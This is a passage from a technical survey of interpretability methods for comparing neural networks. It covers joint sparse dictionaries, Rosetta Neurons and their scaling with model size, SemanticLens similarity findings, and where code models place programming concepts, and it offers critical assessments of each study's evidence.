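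Training for translation gave only a little consistency. Translation was no better after training for consistency than after training for neither. This second result is less certain for images, because the codes from that run also failed the classifier tests within a single network. But the language models gave a similar result without this problem. Their translation score was only 0.23 after training for consistency, compared with 0.66 after training for translation.

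The Coupled SAE, which combines all these objectives, did about as well as a Universal SAE at translation (0.732 against 0.731) and as a crosscoder at consistency (0.795 against 0.794). Each of the older methods was clearly worse on the other score. The crosscoder's consistency also fell to zero when each of its encoders was used alone. Its common code can hide that one network's activations would not have produced the feature by themselves.

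The human study modestly supports the scores. Eight volunteers, who were colleagues and relatives of the researchers, completed 2,063 trials. Each trial showed the images that most strongly activated one feature in one network, and the volunteer chose which of two other sets matched them. One set came from the feature with the same number in a second network, and the other came from a random feature. For SAEs trained without any alignment, volunteers chose the corresponding feature 51.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For Coupled SAEs, they chose it 58.6% of the time when the benchmark rated the feature's alignment as poor and 66.5% of the time when the rating was good.

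Joint dictionaries can be used when matched inputs are scarce, since they worked with only 1% of the data paired. Using distributions alone failed because many different pairings of features can produce the same distribution, and a few known pairs are enough to rule out most of them. The number of pairs may matter more than the percentage. For the image models, 1% was about 12,000 pairs, and reducing this to 0.1%, or 1,200 pairs, gave clearly worse results. The language models did well with 0.1%, but that was about 50,000 pairs.

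The "unpaired" inputs in these experiments were the same images in a different order for each network, so the two distributions did correspond. The experiments therefore don't show that the method works when each network has different images, which semantic matching allows. If two hospitals used images of different patients, forcing the distributions to agree could hide real differences between their networks or create false matches.

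Joint training could also erase what is unique to each network. In a test with artificial data, Dhimoila and colleagues gave two networks 8 shared factors and 24 private ones each. Training for reconstruction alone recovered every private factor but gave shared factors the same index in both networks only 2.5% of the time. Adding translation raised this to 97.5% and still recovered 98.8% of the private factors. But explained variance dropped from 0.994 to 0.847, probably because the private factors don't help rebuild the other network's activations. When the networks had no factors in common, the method reported no shared ones. These results are encouraging, but the artificial networks mixed their factors linearly, and real networks may not.

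### Extending the dictionary to new language models

*SharedSAE*, from September 2026, trains one dictionary for four language models with about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. To select one set of active features for all four, the method rescales each model's code to length 1 so that a model with large activations can't dominate, adds the codes, and keeps the strongest features. In half of the training steps, it selects the features from one random model's code alone, which prepares the encoders to work separately later.

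The shared dictionary explained almost as much variance as a separate SAE for each model, averaging 0.803 compared with 0.831. When features were selected separately for each model, the median correlation between two models' activations for the same feature was 0.785, compared with 0.44 for separately trained SAEs. Part of this improvement is expected because the training rewards agreement.

It does not directly reward agreement in meaning, so the tests with written labels are more informative. The researchers labelled each feature and scored how well the label fitted in each model. For three scores of which texts activate the feature, the correlation between models was above 0.9, so a label that fits well in one model usually fits well in the others. For faithfulness, a score of the feature's effect on the output, the correlation was only 0.37. Another test of how features influence the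 models' output gave a correlation of 0.48. Many features evidently respond to the same things in each model but affect its output differently. The labelling has limits, since only 17% of the features received a label that was clear in at least one model.

After training, a researcher can freeze the dictionary and add another model by training only a new encoder and decoder. When the researchers left out each of the four models in turn and added it later, the frozen dictionary explained on average 98% as much of that model's variance as an SAE trained on it alone. The added model can also use the existing feature labels. Labelling features takes a lot of work, so having to do it only once is the best argument for the extra effort of training a joint dictionary.

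Kim, Mun and Han, in *One Adapter Pair per Model* (August 2026), connect language models through a common space without breaking it into features. Each model has one linear map into the space and another out of it, and all models share a small network on each side. Training requires that a model can recover its own activations from the space, that other models can use those activations, and that activations for the same text lie close together. Researchers can then train a tool such as a classifier or an SAE once in the common space and apply it to every connected model.

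They built the space from four models, then added a fifth, OLMo 2 7B, by fitting only the new model's maps. Classifiers trained on the first four to detect nine properties, such as refusal, toxicity and sentiment, scored an average of 0.959 on the fifth, compared with 0.966 on the original four. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Before training, Kim and colleagues screened out models that didn't align well with Llama. For each candidate, they fitted a linear map and checked how often it picked out the matching text from 4,096. The map succeeded at least 90% of the time for the models they kept and at most 5% for those they rejected. The results therefore don't cover the rejected models, which may have the most interesting differences.

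### When to train a joint dictionary

Semantic matching with neurons as components requires no training, so it is the sensible first step for a one-off comparison of two image networks. It is also the better choice when the networks have no inputs in common. A joint dictionary is worth considering when most neurons are polysemantic and the researcher would have to train SAEs anyway. The computing time is then modest. Thasarathan and colleagues needed about three days on one graphics card. Dhimoila and colleagues used a faster card and needed 40 minutes for image models whose activations they had already stored, and seven hours for language models.

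The extra computing time is easiest to justify for a group of models that researchers will compare repeatedly or expect to add to. A search for unique concepts also needs the controls described earlier, because the training objective affects which features look exclusive to one model. Those controls are repeating the training with several seeds and comparing two copies of the same network trained from different starting weights.

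Researchers can then use semantic embeddings to check the dictionary's correspondences. For each feature that seems shared, they encode each network's activations on the probe dataset separately and compute one semantic embedding per network. If the two embeddings are far apart, the feature probably has different meanings in the two networks, even though it has the same number in both. This check requires an encoder that can run on one network's activations alone, so it suits a Coupled SAE or SharedSAE better than a standard crosscoder.

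## What comparisons show about shared and distinct knowledge

### Two versions of one network

Dreyer and colleagues' closest comparison using SemanticLens was between ResNet50 and ResNet50v2, two image classifiers with the same architecture. ResNet50 was trained for 90 epochs and ResNet50v2 for 600, and ResNet50v2 is more accurate. Both have concepts related to birds. They differ mainly in how specific some of their concepts are. ResNet50 has a neuron for mop-like textures, which helps it recognise both mops and Komondors, and another for a spotted texture, which it uses for both burritos and German shorthaired pointers, a breed with a speckled coat. ResNet50v2 has more concepts for the fur of particular dog breeds, including the Komondor.

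Both networks have to recognise mops and Komondors, since ImageNet has a class for each, but their components divide the visual evidence differently. These examples therefore don't show that either network can recognise an object that the other can't. If we matched their components with a strict threshold, the mop-like texture might count as unique to ResNet50 and the Komondor's coat as unique to ResNet50v2.

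Counts of labelled neurons fit the same pattern. In the last layer, ResNet50v2 has a larger share of neurons labelled as animals than ResNet50 and a smaller share labelled as animal parts. VGG-16 likewise has more high-level concepts than the shallower VGG-13. Dreyer and colleagues connect the ResNet result with earlier findings that long training makes a network's components more class-specific. This explanation is plausible, but the examples are hand-picked, and errors in the labels also affect the counts. For example, a crop that shows most of a dog's head could get the label "dog" even if the neuron responds only to the snout.

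### Which networks are most alike

Dreyer and colleagues also computed directed set similarity between many networks, using DINOv2 as the foundation model. ResNet50v2 was the most similar overall to the other ResNet50 versions, while the original ResNet50 generally had low similarity. They note that similarity correlates with accuracy and training length. ResNet50v2 and the a1 version were trained for 600 epochs, the a2 version for 300, and the original for 90.

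All these versions have 2,048 channels in the last layer, so differences in width can't explain the result. But with only four networks, a random order would put a 600-epoch network first and the 90-epoch network last one time in six. The training recipes also differ in ways other than length, such as how they distort the training images, so we can't attribute the difference to the number of epochs.

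The other comparisons involve networks of different widths, so the number of candidate matches could affect the scores. VGG-13 and VGG-16, like ResNet34, have only 512 channels in the last layer. For three of the reported findings, the table shows how many candidates each component had in the more similar pair and in the less similar one.

| Finding | Direction of the score | More similar pair | Less similar pair |
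|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 is closer to ResNet50 than to ResNet34 | from ResNet101 | 2,048 | 512 |
| | to ResNet101 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| ResNet50 is closer to VGG-16 than to ResNet34 | from ResNet50 | 512 | 512 |
| | to ResNet50 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| VGG-16 is closer to ResNet50 than to VGG-13 | from VGG-16 | 2,048 | 512 |
| | to VGG-16 | 512 | 512 |

The most surprising of the three findings is that ResNet50 is closer to VGG-16 than to ResNet34, even though ResNet50 and ResNet34 belong to the same family of architectures. The paper's heading for this finding has the comparison backwards. The number of candidates can't explain the result, because it is the same for both comparisons. Training could still play a part, because Dreyer and colleagues took their networks from two public collections with different training recipes. The scores towards ResNet101 are the fairer test of the finding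 that ResNets of similar size are more alike.

They also found that layers at similar depths match better. In some cases, the number of candidates makes this result less likely. ResNet50's last block has 2,048 channels and the one before it has 1,024, so when another network's penultimate layer matches ResNet50's penultimate layer best, it does so with half as many candidates as the last block offers.

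Dreyer and colleagues don't discuss a null baseline or error bars for any of these similarities. We would treat the orderings as hypotheses until someone compares the similarities with those between retrained copies of the same network. The link between ResNet50 and VGG-16 would be the most interesting one to test.

### Palm trees and oxen

The best-supported difference in the SemanticLens paper is in how ResNet50v2 and VGG-16 recognise the ImageNet class "ox". Dreyer and colleagues listed valid features, such as curved horns and a wide muzzle, and spurious ones, such as carts, savanna and palm trees. They compared both lists with the neurons each network uses to recognise oxen. Both networks relied on concepts related to carts and savanna, but only the ResNet also relied on palm trees, Indian people and copyright watermarks.

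This result could be an artifact of the method. The analysis left out ResNet neurons whose relevance to "ox" never reached 2.8% on any test image. A single ResNet neuron accounted for up to 60.8% of the relevance, but no VGG neuron exceeded 8.0%. If the VGG spreads its evidence over many neurons, a similar cut-off could easily exclude a weak palm-tree neuron.

The researchers therefore tested how the networks behaved. They used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures with the spurious features but no ox, and compared the networks' "ox" scores for these pictures with those for real photographs of oxen. They measured the separation by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a random ox photograph scores higher than a random generated picture.

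The ResNet's AUC was above 0.98 for pictures of a person, a palm tree or a cart alone. It fell to 0.91 for pictures of all three together, and "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for more than half of these. Both networks had AUCs below 0.9 for pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart in a savanna. Replacing the savanna with palm trees affected the ResNet much more than the VGG, as expected from the analysis of their neurons.

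This test doesn't depend on CLIP's semantic space or on the relevance cut-off, so it is much better evidence than the neuron labels alone. But it covers only one class and one pair of networks, and shows only that the ResNet uses palm trees as evidence for oxen. The VGG may still have neurons that respond to palm trees, and may use them for other classes.

Dreyer and colleagues examined 26 other classes in ResNet50v2 and found that every one relied on neurons for spurious or background features, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". Across several networks, neurons in the wider, more accurate ones aligned better with the valid features. But the narrower VGG-16 has more polysemantic neurons, whose averaged embeddings lie further from any single description. Its lower alignment score may therefore be due as much to these neurons as to missing knowledge.

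### Rosetta Neurons in 2023

Rosetta Neurons are neurons in different models that activate at the same places in the same inputs. Finding them doesn't require a list of labels or a foundation model to compare the meanings of components.

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) looked for them in eight image models trained for very different purposes. Five were recognition models: a ResNet50 trained on class labels, a ResNet50 version of CLIP, two versions of DINO, and MAE. The other three were generators, which turn random numbers into images. The procedure had four steps:

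1. Generate 1,600 images with one generator and run them through a recognition model.
2. Correlate the activation maps of every channel in the generator with those of every channel in the recognition model, over all images and positions.
3. Keep a pair only if each channel is among the other's five closest matches.
4. Repeat this for the other recognition models, keep the generator channels that have a match in all of them, and group channels that represent the same thing.

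About 50 concepts typically remained. For the tench, a fish often pictured in an angler's hands, they included the fish and the angler's head, hand and shirt. They also included contours, shading and skin tone, which a method based on object labels could easily have missed.

Researchers can check a concept by using the generator to produce new images of it. They search for random numbers that give the generator's channel the same activation map as its partner in the recognition model. The generated images showed that one concept was the colour red, though its examples might have suggested "hat".

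The matches also helped reconstruct real photographs with a generator. Adding the matches from all the recognition models raised the signal-to-noise ratio on 5,000 images from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels, which means about 28% less squared error. Random pairs of channels would be unlikely to help in this way. Still, 50 concepts is very few for models with thousands of channels, although requiring a match in every model lowers the count.

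### How the number of matches grows

In June 2026, Dravid and colleagues, including several from the 2023 study, published a much larger study of how the number of Rosetta Neurons changes with model size. They studied neurons in transformers' MLP layers, which process each input position separately. Two neurons counted as a match only if each had its highest correlation with the other.

Each measurement compared two models of similar size from different families, such as Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B. The language models processed about 10 million tokens. The researchers also compared diffusion models with image recognition models on 50,000 generated pictures.

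In both language and vision, the number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with the exponents of about 0.5 to 0.7 given earlier. The smallest language model had about 40,000 neurons and the largest about 2 million. With an exponent of 0.6, the share of neurons that match in the largest model is about a fifth of the share in the smallest. The exponents stayed in a similar range when the researchers allowed more than one nearest neighbour, and the trend was similar when they required a match across three model families.

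The fitted curves explain about 99% of the variation, but each is fitted to only three to six points. The matched share almost certainly falls, but there are too few points to tell whether it follows a power law or another curve that flattens gradually.

The test with untrained networks had already made it unlikely that the matching rule created the trend. As a second control, with trained models, Dravid and colleagues randomly reordered the positions of one model's activations, so that the correlations compared responses to different inputs. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained at any model size, whereas the formula for independent random similarities predicts about 20,000 for two models with 40,000 neurons each.

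The choice of inputs affects which neurons match. The researchers compared OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, with DINOv2, first using real photographs and then generated images. The generated images gave about 93% as many matches, and the two sets of matched neurons had a Jaccard index (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either) of roughly 0.8. These figures imply that about 14% of the neurons that matched on real photographs did not match on generated images.

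DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, is an exception because its number of matches did not rise steadily with size. Dravid and colleagues suspect this is because its training constrains the intermediate layers to resemble those from earlier in training. The scaling law may therefore depend on how a model is trained as well as on its size.

### Matched neurons become more selective

Dravid and colleagues found that matched neurons become more selective as models grow, using different measures for language and vision. For language models, they compared the vector that each neuron adds to the model's internal state with the vector for every token in the vocabulary. A selective neuron's vector is close to the vectors of a few tokens and unrelated to the rest. They measured this selectivity with excess kurtosis, which rose with model size for matched neurons but stayed near zero for the others.

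For vision models, the researchers had GPT-5.4 judge whether the 20 images that most strongly activated each neuron shared one visual feature. In larger models, the share of neurons that passed this test was higher among matched neurons and lower among unmatched ones. To check the judge, the researchers had it predict which of ten new images would strongly activate a neuron. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

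A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is less likely to have an exact counterpart, so some gap between the two groups is expected. The gap's growth with model size is more interesting.

Larger language models also had more matched neurons for specialised text. In Pythia, code and mathematics made up a larger share of the passages that most strongly activated these neurons as model size increased. All the Pythia models trained on the same mixture and amount of text, so the larger ones hadn't been trained on more code.

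One matched neuron could pick out JavaScript from a collection of functions in several programming languages. Selecting the functions that activated it most strongly gave an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means finding all the JavaScript and nothing else. An unmatched neuron that also fired on JavaScript scored 0.09, and a random selection scored 0.06. Further training of GPT-2 on the functions selected using the matched neuron worked nearly as well as training on functions known to be JavaScript. The researchers chose both neurons for this test, so the result doesn't establish how selective matched neurons usually are.

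### Why most neurons have no counterpart

Dravid and colleagues offer a mathematical model to explain why the matched share falls. It assumes that a network has more features to represent than neurons, and that a few features matter much more than the rest. The $r$-th most important feature has importance $w_r$ proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1.

For each feature, the model considers the neuron that represents it most cleanly. The isolation score $s_r$ is the variance in that neuron's activation due to the feature, divided by the variance due to everything else. A network with $N$ neurons can afford only a limited total amount of isolation, which it distributes to solve

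$$\max_{s_r\ge0}\;\sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_r s_r\le\kappa N$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. Because of the logarithm, making an already clean neuron cleaner brings less and less benefit. In the best solution, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that has any, so $w_r/(1+s_r)$ is equal for all of them. This gives

$$s_r=\max\Big(\Big(\frac{r_0}{r}\Big)^{\beta}-1,\;0\Big)$$

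where $r_0$ is the rank at which isolation reaches zero. All features beyond it remain mixed together. The limit on total isolation makes $r_0$ grow in proportion to $N^{1/\beta}$.

Suppose $\beta=2$, $r_0=100$, and a feature needs a score of at least 3 for its neuron to match across networks. The feature ranked 50th scores exactly 3, so 50 features have matching neurons and another 49 are partly isolated. Doubling $r_0$ to 200 takes about four times as many neurons. The number of matches then doubles to 100, but their share of all neurons halves. The existing matches also become cleaner, with the score of the 50th feature rising from 3 to 15. The measurements show the same three changes.

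If two neurons have isolation score $s$ for the same feature, and whatever else affects them is unrelated, their correlation is $s/(1+s)$. This is 0.75 for a score of 3 and 0.94 for a score of 15.

The model assumes that both networks have the same list of features, so no concept in the model is unique to either network. Most neurons still have no counterpart, because they respond to mixtures of the less important features and each network mixes those features differently. This is a good reason not to use the share of unmatched neurons to measure how much two networks' knowledge differs.

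But the model can't be used to prove that real unmatched neurons contain only shared features, because that is one of its assumptions. Dravid and colleagues also didn't measure $\beta$ independently. The observed exponents imply a value between about 1.4 and 2, but any exponent below 1 would fit some value of $\beta$. The growing difference in selectivity is better evidence for the model. A direct test would be to predict each unmatched neuron from all of the other network's neurons, as RSVC does for its concepts. If the predictions were accurate, the two networks would mostly share the information but spread it differently over their neurons.

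### Depth and perspective in DINOv2 and SigLIP

In 2025, Thasarathan and colleagues reported evidence that DINOv2 had features that SigLIP and an ImageNet classifier lacked. Ferrando and colleagues say that these included features for depth and perspective, but in March 2026 they apparently found both in the Gemma 3 encoder, which is a version of SigLIP.

The description of one SigLIP feature mentioned a blurred background that creates a sense of depth. Another described converging lines that recede into the distance.

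The evidence for the perspective feature is suggestive, but the feature described as detecting depth may simply detect background blur. Photographers often blur the background, so a blur feature would fire on many photographs with depth. It might not fire on a street scene where everything is in focus, as a true depth feature should. Both descriptions also came from steering, which scored worse than example images on most of Ferrando and colleagues' own tests.

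Both studies could be right, because they examined different layers and used different dictionaries. Thasarathan and colleagues used the final layer, while Ferrando and colleagues used a middle one. SigLIP could represent perspective in its middle layer but no longer have a separate feature for it in its final layer. Thasarathan and colleagues' Universal SAE also had to represent all three models, while an SAE for SigLIP alone can use all its features for that model.

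At most, the original result supports a claim about DINOv2's final layer under one method. It doesn't show that SigLIP has no representation of depth or perspective anywhere. Ferrando and colleagues also haven't shown that the SigLIP features correspond to the ones in DINOv2. To settle the question, someone could run both models on the same photographs, including scenes with depth but no blur, and check several layers of each model to see whether the features fire in the same places.

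### The same concepts in different layers

Two models can have dedicated neurons for the same concepts but in different locations. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, July 2026) found this in two language models for programming, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. Programming languages suit such a comparison because their grammar supplies a list of concepts in advance. The study used 58 concepts from Python and 57 from Rust, such as loops, imports and function definitions.

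For each concept, Wilam wrote prompts that used it in varied code and recorded which neurons were active in all of them. Other prompts contained the same keyword in a comment, a string or a variable name. If $A$ is the set of neurons active for the real concept and $B$ the set active for the bare keyword, the concept fraction is

$$\frac{|A\setminus B|}{|A|}$$

The two models ranked the concepts similarly by the share of each concept's neurons that respond to its role in the code and not just to the word. The rank correlation was 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust.

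The concept fraction peaked around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen, roughly two thirds of the way through, and at layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek, about a fifth of the way through. Each model used similar layers for both programming languages. If we compared only layer 18 of the two models, we might conclude that DeepSeek lacks many concepts that it represents much earlier.

The agreement on concepts may come partly from the programming languages themselves. Wilam found low fractions for concepts with ambiguous keywords, such as "for" and "if", which also appear in ordinary English comments. This ambiguity is the same for both models. The study also lacks a second copy of either model, which would help show how high the correlation could realistically get.

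The disagreement about layers depends on how we define a concept's location. Wilam used the same cut-off in every layer of both models, counting a neuron as active if the magnitude of its activation exceeded 0.5. But activations may be larger in some layers or models than in others, and the concept fractions nearly vanished with a cut-off of 0.1. Simple classifiers distinguished the real concepts from the bare keywords at least 97.6% of the time in every layer of Qwen. The peak therefore shows where strongly active, dedicated neurons are most common, although the information is available throughout the model.

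Wilam also tested whether removing the concept-specific neurons harmed Qwen's predictions for Python more than removing random ones. Of seven concepts, four passed clearly, two passed narrowly and one failed. Wilam did not run this test for Rust or for DeepSeek.

A cluster can seem unique to one model because of the layer chosen for comparison. In layer 14 of Qwen, nine keywords from Rust's type and trait system had strongly overlapping sets of neurons, with an average overlap of 0.535, compared with 0.112 for random groups. Wilam did not detect this cluster in layer 14 of DeepSeek, but that layer is twice as deep as the layers where DeepSeek's concept fractions peak, so the cluster may be in an earlier layer.
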